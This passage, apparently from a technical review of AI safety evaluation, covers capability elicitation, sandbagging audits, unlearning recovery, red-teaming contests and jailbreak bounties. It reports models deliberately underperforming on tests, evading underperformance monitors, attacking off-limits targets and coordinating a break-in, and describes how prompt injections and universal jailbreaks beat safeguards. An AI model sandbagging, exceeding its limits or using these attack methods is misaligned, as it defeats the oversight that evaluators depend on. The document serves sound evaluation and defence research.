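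Suppose a protocol fails 5% of the time against a carelessly prompted model, 25% of the time against the same model at its best, and 60% of the time against the best attacker in the threat model. Perfect elicitation would close 20 points of the 55-point gap, and closing the other 35 would require a better attacker.

### Why a model attacks below its ability

A safety-trained model may refuse to attack at all. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) reports an extreme case in which OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss scored zero on a set of questions about biological threats because it refused to answer them. After further training, it scored above a human expert baseline.

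Testers can correct for refusals by counting each one as a success, which gives a cautious upper limit on the score. OpenAI did this in some tests of GPT-6 Astra, according to a passage from its system card quoted in *gpt 6 astra the system card alignment and what comes next*. The commentary adds that the few large jumps in Astra's scores probably came from this correction rather than greater ability. The correction would be useless for an attacker that refuses most of the time, since the limit would be close to 100%.

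Poor prompting is harder to notice because the model still attempts the task. Some older models gave worse answers to users who introduced themselves as uneducated. The amount of reasoning also affects measured ability. According to OpenAI's *GPT 5 6 August Updates*, the company tests dangerous abilities at the highest reasoning setting. A missing tool can also lower measured ability. Wallace and colleagues gave their model a web browser because earlier work had shown that browsing substantially raised scores on biology tests.

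A model that learned about attacks from human writing may also stick to human methods when it could find better ones. The attackers that beat KataGo learned by playing against it, and they found weaknesses that human players had apparently missed.

Finally, a model may sandbag, or deliberately underperform on a test. Apollo Research's *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)* reports that GPT-5, a 2025 model, sometimes sandbagged to avoid losing abilities it needed for a long-term goal.

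A low score can result from any of these causes or from a real lack of ability. To measure how much ability an elicitation method recovers, researchers therefore need a positive control, which here is a model with a hidden ability of known size.

### Password-locked models

In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) made such controls by training models of about seven billion parameters. The models learned to give a strong model's answers when the prompt contained a password, and otherwise to imitate a weaker model, in most cases one with a billion parameters. The researchers then tried to recover the hidden ability without the password, and compared the result to the model's score when given the password.

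The experiments used programming problems, competition mathematics, multiple-choice questions, and a task where the model had to explain what was wrong with a piece of code. Fine-tuning on a single good demonstration was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance when answers were long. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred demonstrations, perhaps because a one-letter answer carries little information and is easy to memorise. Demonstrations from one branch of mathematics unlocked the others, and programming demonstrations helped to unlock mathematics. Demonstrations from a subject the lock had never covered helped much less.

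Poor demonstrations did not restore the locked models' full ability, however many the researchers used. Models given demonstrations from Llama 7B, a weaker model, outperformed it but often stayed far below their full ability. Greenblatt and colleagues point out that this weakens the conclusions of Anthropic's 2024 tests of Claude 3, which relied on demonstrations from an earlier Claude model. In the code-explanation task, even reference answers did not restore full performance, probably because the locked model could not imitate them closely.

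This is a serious problem for oversight tests, because a good demonstration is an attack that works, and testers who have one already know a weakness in the protocol. Until they find one, they can offer the model only failed or mediocre attempts, the kind of demonstration that recovered the least ability.

Reinforcement learning needs no demonstrations, only a way to recognise success, and in an oversight test the testers can usually check whether an attack got through. Reinforcement learning recovered most of the hidden performance in programming and code explanation. It did worse in mathematics because the locked model rarely produced a right answer to reward. The attacker that learned nothing from its games against the later chess program probably had the same difficulty. Training first on mediocre demonstrations and then with reinforcement learning often produced high scores in fewer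 steps. Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026), in *Exploration Hacking*, found that reinforcement learning can fail to bring out an ability that researchers have trained a model to withhold, although fine-tuning on examples quickly recovered it.

The high recovery rates may be optimistic. Greenblatt and colleagues added most of their locks by fine-tuning a finished model. They also trained some very small models with the lock in place from the start, and these took two to four times as much data to unlock. In addition, the researchers had just trained the main models to show the strong behaviour whenever the password appeared, and an ability that a model picked up incidentally might be harder to bring out. The method also measures only what some prompt could reveal, and a model with better tools may be able to do more.

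In *The Elicitation Game* (2025), Hofstätter and colleagues used the same kind of control to compare elicitation methods. They tried worked examples in the prompt, training against refusals, and fine-tuning on correct answers. According to Jang and colleagues' summary of the results, methods that involved fine-tuning were generally the most effective.

### An auditing game

Greenblatt and colleagues knew that their models were hiding something, which real testers don't know. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) studied whether testers could find out. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems, ran the auditing game with researchers from FAR.AI and Anthropic. A red team of three or four people prepared five models, and a blue team of the same size had to work out which were sandbagging.

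Two of the models, Cedar and Oak, underperformed unless the prompt contained a trigger. Cedar did so on most tests, and Oak only on a set of hacking exercises. Both had learned to imitate a weaker model, so their mistakes looked natural. The other three models were benign, but the red team tried to make them look suspicious. One switched languages while reasoning, another overused double negatives, and the third was a copy of a small model, padded to look like a large one.

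The blue team first had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try different prompts and examine the models' internal activity. It then had another 80 in which it could also train the models.

| | Without training | With training |
|---|---|---|
| Sandbagging models flagged | 1 of 2 | 1 of 2 |
| Benign models flagged | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| Models classified correctly | 1 of 5 | 2 of 5 |

Guessing at random would classify two and a half of the five correctly on average. In the first phase, the blue team was confident that only one model was fit to deploy, and it chose Cedar. Changing the prompt was especially misleading, because it often improved benign models as much as sandbagging ones. A detector that looked for signs of deception in the models' internal activity flagged Cedar, but it also responded to the double negatives, and the team didn't trust it enough to rely on it.

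Training on a single correct demonstration exposed Cedar's sandbagging in the second phase. It would probably have exposed Oak's as well, but the team ran out of time before it could train any model on the hacking exercises. The team did train Oak on other tasks, on which Oak was not sandbagging. Oak's hacking did not improve, so the team lowered its estimate of the probability that Oak was sandbagging from 93% to 49%. When the researchers later trained Oak on one hacking demonstration, its score on the hacking exercises rose by about 35 percentage points.

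Taylor and colleagues conclude that sandbagging may be easier to remove than to detect. One demonstration of the task restored full performance in both sandbagging models. It also raised the scores of some benign models, including one by ten points on a science test, so it produced false alarms when used to detect sandbagging. These false alarms do no harm to someone preparing a test attacker, who wants the strongest attacker available and doesn't need to know whether an improvement came from ending deliberate underperformance or from correcting a bad habit.

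However, some of the improvement may be new ability. Oak's trigger raised its hacking score by only 13 points, so the demonstration added much more than the red team had hidden. The higher figure is the right one to use if the threat model allows the attacker to train, but it may exaggerate what a model could do in deployment without further training.

Training against refusals improved none of the models and made most scores worse. It had worked in earlier studies, including *The Elicitation Game*, but Taylor and colleagues note that those studies often used training data much closer to the test. An attacker that no longer refuses, like those in the capability-scaling study by Panfilov and colleagues, may therefore still underperform in other ways.

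The game had one blue team and ten models, five of them from an easier practice round, which is too few to estimate a detection rate reliably. Both sandbagging models in the main game also came from the same original model and had been trained to underperform automatically. A model that decides for itself when to hold back could be harder to bring to its full ability, because it might adapt to the attempt. It could also be easier to catch, because its written reasoning might reveal the plan.

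### Altering the model instead of its inputs

Fine-tuning is an example of a more general approach, in which evaluators give themselves more access than the attacker they are worried about. Let R*_in be the worst-case risk from attackers who can only choose a model's inputs, and R*_mod the worst-case risk from attackers who can also alter its weights or internal activations. Extra access never lowers the worst-case risk, so

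R*_in ≤ R*_mod.

This inequality compares the best attack of each kind, but evaluators have only the attacks they managed to find. If the search among alterations is as thorough as the search among inputs, it should do at least as well. To cover every input attack, including those nobody has found, an altering attack â must satisfy

R*_mod − R(P, â) ≤ R*_mod − R*_in.

It may fall short of the best alteration by no more than the advantage that the extra access provides. Evaluators can't observe the shortfall or the advantage, so they have to test the method on cases where they can compare the two kinds of attack.

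Che and colleagues made this comparison on 65 versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from 2024. Eight "unlearning" methods, which are meant to remove selected knowledge, had suppressed the models' knowledge of hazardous biology. The researchers saved eight versions from different stages of training with each method and added one published model. They then tried to recover the knowledge with 11 attacks, five that changed only the input and six that altered the model. The table gives the share of multiple-choice questions that the best version from each method answered correctly, where guessing would score about 25%.

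| Unlearning method | Before attack | Best input attack | Best alteration |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (unmodified model) | 70% | 75% | 71% |
| GradDiff | 25% | 27% | 67% |
| RMU | 26% | 34% | 57% |
| RMU + LAT | 32% | 39% | 64% |
| RepNoise | 29% | 30% | 65% |
| ELM | 24% | 38% | 71% |
| RR | 26% | 28% | 66% |
| TAR | 28% | 29% | 36% |
| PB&J | 31% | 32% | 64% |

Averaged over the eight methods, the best input attack raised the score by about 4.5 points and the best alteration of the model raised it by about 34. An evaluator limited to input attacks would have concluded that most of these models had lost the knowledge, when a small amount of training could bring it back. None of the fine-tuning attacks used more than 16 training steps or 128 examples, and for six of the eight methods, a single training step raised the score by more than 25 points. TAR resisted better, but it had also damaged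 the model, which often struggled to write fluently.

The better of two kinds of fine-tuning matched or beat the best input attack on 64 of the 65 models (98%). The researchers then ran a harder test, using private attacks from the UK AI Security Institute that most of the team could not see. Fine-tuning matched or beat these on 60 of the 65 models (92%). Most of the models are successive versions from the same few training runs, so they are not independent trials, and the 92% may not carry over to a new unlearning method.

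This reasoning failed for the unmodified model, which is not one of the 65. An input attack raised its score to 75%, while the best altering attack reached only 71%. By the first inequality above, the worst case with full access is at least 75%, so the altering attacks fell at least four points short of it. Fine-tuning probably had little to add because the model had no suppressed knowledge to recover. Evaluators can avoid this particular error by running both kinds of attack and keeping the higher result.

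Altering the model also helped to predict which models would be vulnerable to input attacks. When the researchers used four attacks as predictors, the correlation between predicted and actual vulnerability was 0.77 with input attacks alone and 0.83 when they could include alterations. They repeated the study with nine models, testing whether attacks could overcome refusals. Fine-tuning again tended to do better than input attacks, but nine models were too few to establish a reliable correlation.

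This approach suits questions about what a model knows or can do, such as how strong a test attacker might become. It is less suitable for testing a monitor, because an evaluator who can retrain the monitor can teach it to approve everything. The upper limit on its failure rate is then 100%, whatever the monitor's quality. Similarly, the limit on training in the experiments by Che and colleagues matters because a model trained on enough biology could learn the material from scratch, and its score would no longer show what the unlearning had left behind.

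### A worst-case estimate for an open-weight model

Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI used fine-tuning to inform the decision whether to release gpt-oss in August 2025. A company can't recall an open-weight model, and anyone who downloads it can retrain it, so the released version's behaviour is a poor guide to what the model might do after an attacker retrains it. The researchers assumed an attacker who had technical skill, strong training software, specialist data and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but who could not build a comparable model from scratch.

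OpenAI researchers played the attacker themselves, using the company's best reinforcement learning methods on the larger gpt-oss model. They trained one version to stop refusing unsafe requests, which brought its refusals close to zero without reducing its general ability. They then trained other versions to be as capable as possible in biology and in hacking, and compared them with o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had judged to be below its "High" level of risk in both fields. OpenAI expects a model at the "High" level to add significantly to existing dangers.

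Training raised many of the biology scores substantially, partly because the model no longer refused and partly because it had become more capable. The trained model scored one point higher than o3 on one of OpenAI's four biology tests and lower on the other three. On tests run with SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological threats, it scored about the same as o3 on average.

Training gpt-oss for hacking raised its score on professional-level exercises slightly, but by less than the margin of error. Neither gpt-oss nor o3 completed any of five simulated network intrusions without hints. The researchers also tried fine-tuning on successful examples, choosing the best of several proposed actions at each step, and allowing repeated attempts. They report that none of these methods added more than four points or would have brought gpt-oss up to o3's level. By extending the curve for repeated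 attempts, they estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 tries per exercise to solve 75% of the professional set. An attacker working offline might manage that many, but one trying to stay hidden on a live system probably could not.

According to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), OpenAI's safety advisory group reviewed these tests and concluded that the model did not reach the High level in either field. OpenAI then released the model.

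These scores come from one team's attack, so they are lower bounds on what the assumed attacker could achieve, even though the paper's title includes the term "worst-case". Wallace and colleagues give several reasons why their attack may have fallen short. Their training data were limited and covered the necessary skills unevenly. More training on general text might have restored knowledge that OpenAI had filtered out. They also used simple tools, although other studies had improved results by splitting a task among several agents.

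The simple tools are a particular concern for the hacking result, because most of the failures the researchers saw came from general weaknesses that a better set-up might have reduced, such as poor time management, mishandled tools and giving up too soon. Several methods levelled off at about the same score, which is some evidence of a real limit, but attacks on image classifiers have also levelled off before a different kind of attack did better.

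The comparison with other open-weight models is cautious because the researchers retrained gpt-oss but not the others. This underestimates the other models' worst case and makes gpt-oss look more dangerous by comparison. Before retraining, though, at least one existing open model scored about as well as gpt-oss on most biology tests.

### Models that recognise tests

Elicitation assumes that a model tries as hard in a test as it would elsewhere. Researchers have reason to doubt this when the model's written reasoning mentions that it might be in a test. Apollo Research could not rule out that such awareness partly explained Claude Sonnet 4.5's low rates of deception, according to Fortune's *‘I think you’re testing me’* (2025). Developers' 2026 system cards report more of this awareness. Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5, released in June, was significantly more likely than the company's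 earlier models to mention being tested.

For the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI replayed 54,218 real programming tasks from its own staff, using a model to simulate the tools' responses. GPT-6 Astra's reasoning showed awareness of a test in 9.6% of these runs, compared with 2.8% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The rate was 0.76% in the original work, which several models had done. When a judge model was asked to pick the real run from a pair, it wrongly chose Astra's simulated run 42.6% of the time. It would have chosen a perfect imitation 50% of the time, so the simulation was fairly realistic but still distinguishable.

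Rates were much higher in Apollo's tests, which used artificial scenarios designed to tempt a model into deception or sabotage. Astra mentioned being tested in 41.1% of runs at a very high reasoning setting and 50.6% at the maximum, compared with 27.7% for an earlier model, GPT-5.5, at the very high setting. Raising the reasoning effort to bring out a model's full ability may therefore make it more likely to recognise the test. Apollo concluded that, because of this awareness and the short testing period, Astra's low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about its alignment.

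OpenAI checked whether Astra behaved better in the replayed tasks because it recognised them as tests. Astra had 53% fewer serious violations than GPT-5.6 Sol overall, and about 57% fewer on tasks where neither model showed awareness of a test. Stated recognition therefore doesn't explain the improvement, though unstated recognition still could. The newsletter Transformer points out that Astra writes down less of its reasoning than earlier models, so its true rate of recognition may be higher than the measured one.

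Recognition can also have the opposite effect, because a model that believes nothing around it is real may be more reckless than it would be in use. In simulated hacking tests by the UK AI Security Institute, Astra sometimes attacked targets that were off limits, and its reasoning often considered that the environment might be simulated. The institute could not yet tell how much this belief affected Astra's actions. It also noted that in real incidents, other companies' models had wrongly called parts of an environment simulated before overstepping their limits.

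Most of these figures come from tests of what a model chooses to do, whereas a test attacker is instructed to attack. The attacker may know that it is in a test and still try its hardest, so recognition alone doesn't invalidate the result. Recognition matters if the model also has a reason to hold back, as GPT-5 did when a high score would have meant losing abilities. OpenAI also found that Astra, when instructed to underperform, could do so without being caught by monitors designed to detect underperformance.

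A simple calculation shows how large the effect on a protocol's score could be. Suppose an attacker recognises a share r of its attempts as tests, holds back completely in a share h of those, and otherwise succeeds with probability s. The measured success rate is then

s(1 − rh).

If r is 50.6%, as in Apollo's tests at the maximum setting, and the attacker holds back every time it recognises a test, a true success rate of 20% would appear as 9.9%. This is only an illustration, because Apollo measured how often Astra mentioned a test, not how often it held back. Testers can't use the formula to correct a real result. They can only roughly estimate r from the model's reasoning, and their estimate may be too low if the model recognises tests without mentioning them. They can estimate h only if they already know how well the attacker performs when it tries.

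## Evidence from public contests and systems in use

A tester can run a model attacker thousands of times, but the runs share the same training and tend to repeat the same kinds of attack. A contest widens the search by paying hundreds of people with different experience to attack one system. In Nasr and colleagues' contest, people succeeded even in the scenarios where the automated search had failed. Larger contests, and bounties on safeguards that companies have deployed, give a better idea of what such a crowd can find and how strongly its failure to break a system suggests that the system is robust.

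### Two contests with AI agents

Gray Swan, a company that hosts red-teaming contests, ran one in March and April 2025 with the UK AI Security Institute and several AI developers. Almost 2,000 people attacked agents built on 22 models, competing for $171,800 in prizes. The agents did simulated jobs in 44 scenarios, and an attack succeeded if it made an agent break its rules. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou et al., 2025) reports about 1.8 million attempts and more than 62,000 successes.

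The success rate was 3.4% per attempt and averaged 12.7% per user session. But people found successful attacks on every model and for every type of forbidden behaviour, so an attacker who could keep trying would eventually have succeeded in every case. Instructions planted in material that the agent read worked in 27.1% of sessions, compared with 5.7% for direct conversation, so a test limited to conversation would have missed much of the risk.

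Gray Swan held another contest in late 2025 with a stricter definition of success, which required the agent to do something harmful and hide it in its final reply to the user. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, report that 464 people made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times. Success rates ranged from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. Even so, at least one attack succeeded against Opus 4.5 in 13 of the 37 scenarios (35%) in the main rounds.

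Successes against each model rose roughly in proportion to attempts until the end, so there was no sign that the attackers were running out of ideas. But they probably reused attacks that had already worked, so the number of scenarios beaten for the first time would better indicate how much was left to find.

Dziemian and colleagues describe their rates as an upper bound on vulnerability to single-turn attacks, because participants knew more about the agent's task than a real attacker usually would. For attackers who do have that knowledge, the rates are still lower bounds. A system in use can break an assumption behind its threat model. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated coordinated a break-in at the model-sharing platform Hugging Face in July 2026.

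### Attacks that work on other models

The organisers of both contests replayed successful attacks against other models. Zou and colleagues tried 4,700 selected attacks on 19 models, including two that had not been in the contest. The attacks beat most models in 20% to 60% of scenarios with one attempt per scenario, and in close to 100% with ten.

Dziemian and colleagues replayed attacks against other models and found that those that had beaten a robust model worked much more widely than those that had beaten a weak one. The 44 attacks that had beaten Opus 4.5 succeeded 44% to 81% of the time against each of the other models. Attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL, one of the more vulnerable models, never succeeded against Opus 4.5. Zou and colleagues saw the same pattern and suggest using transfer between models as a rough measure of an attack's strength.

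Attacks collected against an easy target may therefore be a poor test of a hard one. Most of the attacks that Dziemian and colleagues replayed had been collected against less robust models, and only 2.5% of the collection worked on Opus 4.5. A company that tested Opus 4.5 only with this collection would have got a reassuring result, even though people had beaten the model in a third of scenarios. The transfer rates may also be somewhat inflated, because participants could adapt an attack from one model to the next during the contest.

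More capable models were not clearly harder to attack in the late-2025 contest, although Panfilov and colleagues found that more capable targets are harder for model attackers to beat. Across the contest's 13 models, the correlation between scores on a science test and attack success was −0.31, which is too weak to distinguish from chance with so few models. Robustness depended more on which company had trained the model.

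### People compared with automated attacks

Contests rarely test people and automated attacks under the same conditions. Li, Han and colleagues (2024) came closer to doing so in *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*, which used 240 harmful requests and four defences that were new at the time. Up to three experienced red-teamers, one after another, each had 30 minutes to get a harmful answer through conversation. Li, Han and colleagues compared them with six automated attacks, each limited to a single message, and counted the automated attacks as successful on a request if any of the six worked.

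On the three defences that could be tested against both people and automated attacks, people's success rate was 19.6 to 65.4 percentage points higher. People succeeded 70.4% of the time against a fourth, closed defence called Cygnet, although its designers had reported that automated attacks never did. Cygnet had resisted automated attacks better than a related defence called RR, but people beat Cygnet more often than they beat RR.

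It is unclear how much of the difference came from the attackers being human, because the people, unlike the automated attacks, could send several messages in a conversation. More than 91% of their successful attacks took more than one message. But two of the automated attacks had access to the model's internals, which the people lacked. Li and colleagues warn against treating the results as a like-for-like comparison, and suggest restricting people to one message or giving automated attacks several. Model attackers can now learn over many rounds, as those of Jain and colleagues did, so the 2024 gap is a poor guide to how far today's automated attacks fall short.

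In a separate test, red-teamers tried to recover biological knowledge that developers had removed from a model. They had 240 hours in total, with no individual time limit. They succeeded less often than against any of the four defences, but still beat the automated attacks. Li and colleagues suspect that people with a background in biology would have done better.

### Who takes part, and what they keep back

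The number of people who enter a contest is a poor measure of the effort behind it. *Breaking Guardrails, Facing Walls* (Bozdemir, Bertollo and Burgess, 2025) describes a ten-day contest in which 504 people registered but only 217 were active. About 98% of active players solved the first task, and about 34% solved the last.

A few people can also account for most of what a contest discovers. Dziemian and colleagues looked for groups of nearly identical attacks that worked in at least three scenarios, and found five. One participant wrote every attack in the largest group, which covered 21 scenarios and nine models. Three other groups came from one person each. If those four people had not taken part, the contest might have missed some of its most general attacks.

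If one person in 200 could find the attack that matters, a random group of 464 people has a 90% chance of including at least one such person, and a group of 183 has a 60% chance. The chance of finding the attack is lower, because that person must also choose the right target and keep trying. In the late-2025 contest, most models had 130 to 160 attackers each, so uneven attention probably doesn't explain the ranking of models, but it could still explain why a particular scenario survived.

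Participants may also withhold their best attacks, because once they report an attack, the developer can fix the weakness and the attack may no longer work. The spring 2025 contest offered prizes for speed and for the first success against a target, which discouraged people from waiting until the last day. But participants could still save an attack for a later contest or a better-paid bounty. The incentive to do so has probably grown, since Gray Swan held six rounds of its newer contest between late 2025 and August 2026, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). None of these studies estimates how much people held back.

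### One safeguard in successive tests

The two-stage filter that Cunningham and colleagues tested is one of Anthropic's constitutional classifiers. The company writes a list of permitted and forbidden content, has a model generate examples of both, and trains classifiers on those examples. Testers look for a universal jailbreak, one method that gets detailed answers to nearly all harmful questions in a field. Someone without expertise would need such a method for a long technical project, because occasional answers would not be enough.

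*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) reports the first private bounty. Anthropic invited 405 of 800 applicants and offered up to $15,000 for a method that got the protected model to answer ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. About 183 people actively took part, for an estimated 4,720 hours in total (90% interval: 3,242 to 7,417). None of the methods in their 113 reports got answers to all ten questions with even half the detail of an unprotected model's answers.

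In February 2025, Anthropic ran a week-long public demonstration with eight questions about chemical weapons. Nobody passed all eight in the first five days, but four entrants did in the last two. Anthropic judged one of their methods universal and another borderline. The table compares these tests with four later ones. In the later tests, "high-risk" means that an attack answered more than five of eight questions with at least half the detail of an unprotected model.

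| System tested | Effort | High-risk attacks | Attacks that answered every question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prototype, private bounty | 183 active people, about 4,720 hours | 9 reports answered more than six of ten questions | 0 |
| Public demonstration, 2025 | 339 people, about 3,700 hours | not reported | 4, of which 1 was clearly universal |
| Separate input and output classifiers | 695,000 queries | 13 | 4, after 27 hours on average |
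| One classifier that reads questions and answers together | 226,000 queries | 2 | 1, after 100 hours |
| Two-stage filter | 569,000 queries | 5 | 0 |
| Production version | 198,000 queries, about 1,736 hours | 1, after 30 hours | 0 |

The first result was evidence of robustness because participants knew how the system was built, and most could revise a failed report after learning which answers had passed. But the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary users' traffic, so Anthropic could not have deployed it. If each active participant counts as one failed campaign, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 1.6% on the chance that another person from the same pool would succeed. At that rate, between five and six of 339 people would succeed on average. Four entrants passed the public demonstration, so its outcome was compatible with the earlier result even if the safeguard had been equally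 strong both times.

The null result also depended on what Anthropic counted as a failure. One report seemed to contain a universal jailbreak, but the company traced it to an error that let up to 128 tokens through after the classifier had raised an alarm. Sharma and colleagues excluded the report because the classifier had worked. A worst-case estimate for the whole system should include such errors, because an attacker could exploit them too. The grading, in contrast, overstated how well some attacks worked. Many of the highest-scoring reports exploited the grading scheme with long or loosely related answers, which Sharma and colleagues thought were much less useful than their scores implied.

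Later versions appear stronger, but the number of successful attacks is small. At the rate for the separate input and output classifiers, 198,000 queries would produce 3.7 high-risk attacks on average, and one or none about 12% of the time. The single attack on the production version is therefore moderate evidence of improvement, and this evidence is weaker still because queries from the same person are not independent. Cunningham and colleagues also changed the questions and payments between some tests. Experts outside the bounty did break the two-stage filter, so the zero in the table for the paid crowd was not the worst case.

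The definition of a successful jailbreak became a public issue in June 2026, when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5. According to HEAL Security, the company said that more than 1,000 hours of bounty testing had produced no universal jailbreak, and within days a well-known red-teamer claimed to have bypassed the safeguards. Anthropic replied that some of the published outputs came from elsewhere and that the rest contained only public information, as Kovacs reports for SecurityWeek. That month the US government also ordered Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 and its restricted counterpart, Mythos 5, after a jailbreak that Anthropic described as potentially "narrow, non-universal", according to Willison (2026). The company's claim about universal jailbreaks may well have been true, but it did not rule out a narrower failure that a government would consider serious.

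### How long experts need

The UK AI Security Institute measures safeguards by how long its own experts take to defeat them. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, compares two leading systems released six months apart. The experts took about ten minutes to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse in the earlier system, using a publicly known weakness. For the later system, they took more than seven hours, about 40 times as long, and needed a new method. By the time of the report, the institute had found a universal jailbreak in every system it had tested.

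This comparison covers two selected systems in one of the best-defended fields, so it does not show an average rate of progress. In *State of Jailbreaks* (2025), Davies, who works at the institute, puts the time at five hours for biological misuse and ten minutes for other harmful requests. The experts' times measure how long it took to make a model comply, and some of its answers may have been wrong.

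In 2026 tests of safeguards against hacking requests, experts still found universal jailbreaks within hours. The institute took six hours to develop one for GPT-5.5, according to The Decoder. OpenAI then updated its safeguards, but a configuration problem prevented the institute from checking the final version. For GPT-5.6, the institute found universal jailbreaks in every round of testing before release, some of them within hours, according to the security vendor Penligent, which cites OpenAI's system card. OpenAI fixed the specific attacks, but the institute expected further testing to uncover similar ones.

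An expert's time to success is an upper limit on the time the best attacker would need, since a better attacker might be faster. It leaves out the years the expert spent building tools and knowledge, so it is a poor guide to how long a beginner would need. Testers also cannot convert it into hours of crowd effort, because thousands of hours from people who would never find a weakness may be worth less than one day from someone who would.

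### What an unclaimed bounty implies about cost

Security economics offers another way to interpret a failed search. If a company offers a large prize for breaking its system and nobody claims it, finding a break probably costs more than the prize. Otherwise someone could have profited by finding one.

Searching for a break is worthwhile on average if the prize V is greater than c/p, the expected cost per success, where c is the cost of a person's search and p is the chance that it wins. Suppose the prize is $15,000 and a search takes 100 hours, which a person values at $50 each, so c is $5,000. With a 10% chance of success, the expected cost of a break is $50,000, and this person has no financial reason to try. With a 50% chance, it is $10,000, and the prize is worth pursuing. Five people who each had a 50% chance and worked independently would all fail only about 3% of the time, so an unclaimed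 prize is evidence that few such people tried.

The prize is a rough lower bound on the cost of a break only if enough skilled people hear about the contest, are allowed to enter, have time to search, trust the company to pay, and have no better use for what they find. Anthropic's first bounty met these conditions only in part. It was open to invited participants, and it paid for partial success. If payment rose in proportion to the number of questions answered, answering a tenth question after the first nine added only $1,500. Anthropic paid out $95,000 in total, or about $20 per estimated hour of work, which would not attract many professionals for the money alone. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that larger incentives might have produced stronger attacks.

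The public demonstration shows how quickly such a lower bound can fail. Anthropic added prizes on the third day, including $20,000 for the first universal jailbreak, and a team won it before the week was over. The winners' costs may have been $20,000 or more, since some people also attack systems for recognition or enjoyment. For the same reason, someone who enjoys the work may find a break less costly than the prize suggests.

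FAR.AI, a research non-profit, estimates the cost of breaking a model by paying to search for attacks. Its toolkit automatically recombines known jailbreak techniques, and an attack counts as universal if it succeeds on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a field. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) puts the cost of finding a universal attack at $58 for Grok 4.5 and under $300 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The toolkit found none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and FAR.AI estimates that finding one this way would cost more than $14,000.

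The accompanying technical report, *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), warns against simply dividing the money spent by the number of jailbreaks found. An attacker needs only one jailbreak, and 300 minor variations on a single jailbreak are harder to find than 300 unrelated ones, even though the average cost per jailbreak is the same.

The low estimate is stronger evidence about the best attacker than the high one. The $58 search found a universal jailbreak in Grok 4.5, so the best attacker needs to spend no more than that. The $14,000 estimate applies only to an attacker who uses FAR.AI's toolkit, and FAR.AI found about ten times as many universal jailbreaks for some models with expert help. At $200 an hour, an expert who broke a model in ten hours would cost $2,000. The UK institute's experts had broken pre-release versions of GPT-5.6 within hours, though OpenAI blocked those attacks before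 FAR.AI tested the model.

An unclaimed bounty is even weaker evidence of robustness against AI attackers than against human ones, because the minimum attack cost it implies depends on how much people want to be paid for their time, and an AI model isn't paid.

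## How to argue that a test attacker is close to the best possible

A failed campaign or an unclaimed prize is evidence about the attackers who took part. To say anything about stronger ones, a developer has to argue that the test attacker comes close to the best attacker the protocol could meet. The claim to defend is that worst-case risk exceeds measured risk by no more than a stated margin m,

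R*(P) ≤ R̂(P, â) + m,

for a named class of attackers and a limited period.

The margin has to cover sampling error as well as the attacker gap. Suppose the test attacker succeeds in 50 of 1,000 independent attempts, or 5%, and the developer states a margin of five points. The developer is then claiming that no attacker in the class succeeds more than 10% of the time. The 95% upper bound on the test attacker's success rate is about 6.3%, so sampling error takes up 1.3 points of the margin. The developer still has to show that the best attacker's success rate is at most 3.7 points higher than the test attacker's.

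The claim needs a time limit because attack methods improve and developers change their systems. Without one, the class of attackers would include people using methods that nobody has invented yet.

### Replacing the real adversary

*When does capability elicitation bound risk?* (Joshua Clymer, Redwood Research) describes the reasoning behind such claims as a substitution. The developer replaces the untrusted person or model with a "bounding adversary" that is at least as dangerous, and measures what the replacement can do. If R(P, â) is at least as high as R(P, r) for every real adversary r in the class, the attacker gap is zero. If the developer allows a margin, R(P, â) can be slightly lower. The replacement only has to be dangerous to this protocol under the conditions of the test, and doesn't have to be more capable in general, as the programs that beat KataGo showed.

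Clymer distinguishes two kinds of elicitation that use similar techniques. In "human-bounding" elicitation, a red team stands in for the people who might misuse a model. In "generalization-bounding" elicitation, evaluators replace the model with a version they have prepared, which behaves at least as dangerously as the original might in deployment.

The argument about people comes down to comparing labour and skill. Clymer's example is a red team of 100 full-time contractors standing in for terrorists who act alone. The team probably outnumbers them, and its members are probably more skilled. This comparison has four premises:

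- The developer has named the right adversaries. Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, point out that this means working out who they are, what resources they have and how motivated they would be. The premise fails if a better-funded group takes an interest.
- The red team matches those adversaries in skill, time and motivation. A team of 100 may well outmatch a few lone attackers, but not everyone who uses a popular chatbot.
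- The red team can use any method that the adversaries can. Clymer argues that published methods reach both sides, which is true, but an adversary may have a private one.
- The system and its surroundings stay as they were in the test. A new tool or a better way of prompting can make the same model more dangerous.

An open-weight model would eventually face the whole machine-learning research community, and Clymer doubts that any developer could build a bounding adversary for that community. If the model stays on the developer's servers, the developer can treat its use as a series of short periods with fixed conditions and repeat the test in each. This works only if the developer notices when those conditions change and can restrict the model in time.

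### Why a model is harder to replace than a person

Comparing labour and skill doesn't help when the adversary is the model itself, because the evaluators are still trying to find out how capable it is. They can prompt a "helpful-only" model, which developers have trained to answer every request, to attack, or they can train the model on the dangerous task. The table lists each approach's premises and how they can fail.

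| Approach | Premise | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting a helpful-only model | Evaluators have listed the reasons the model might underperform | The list includes refusals and sandbagging but leaves out a habit of imitating what a person would do |
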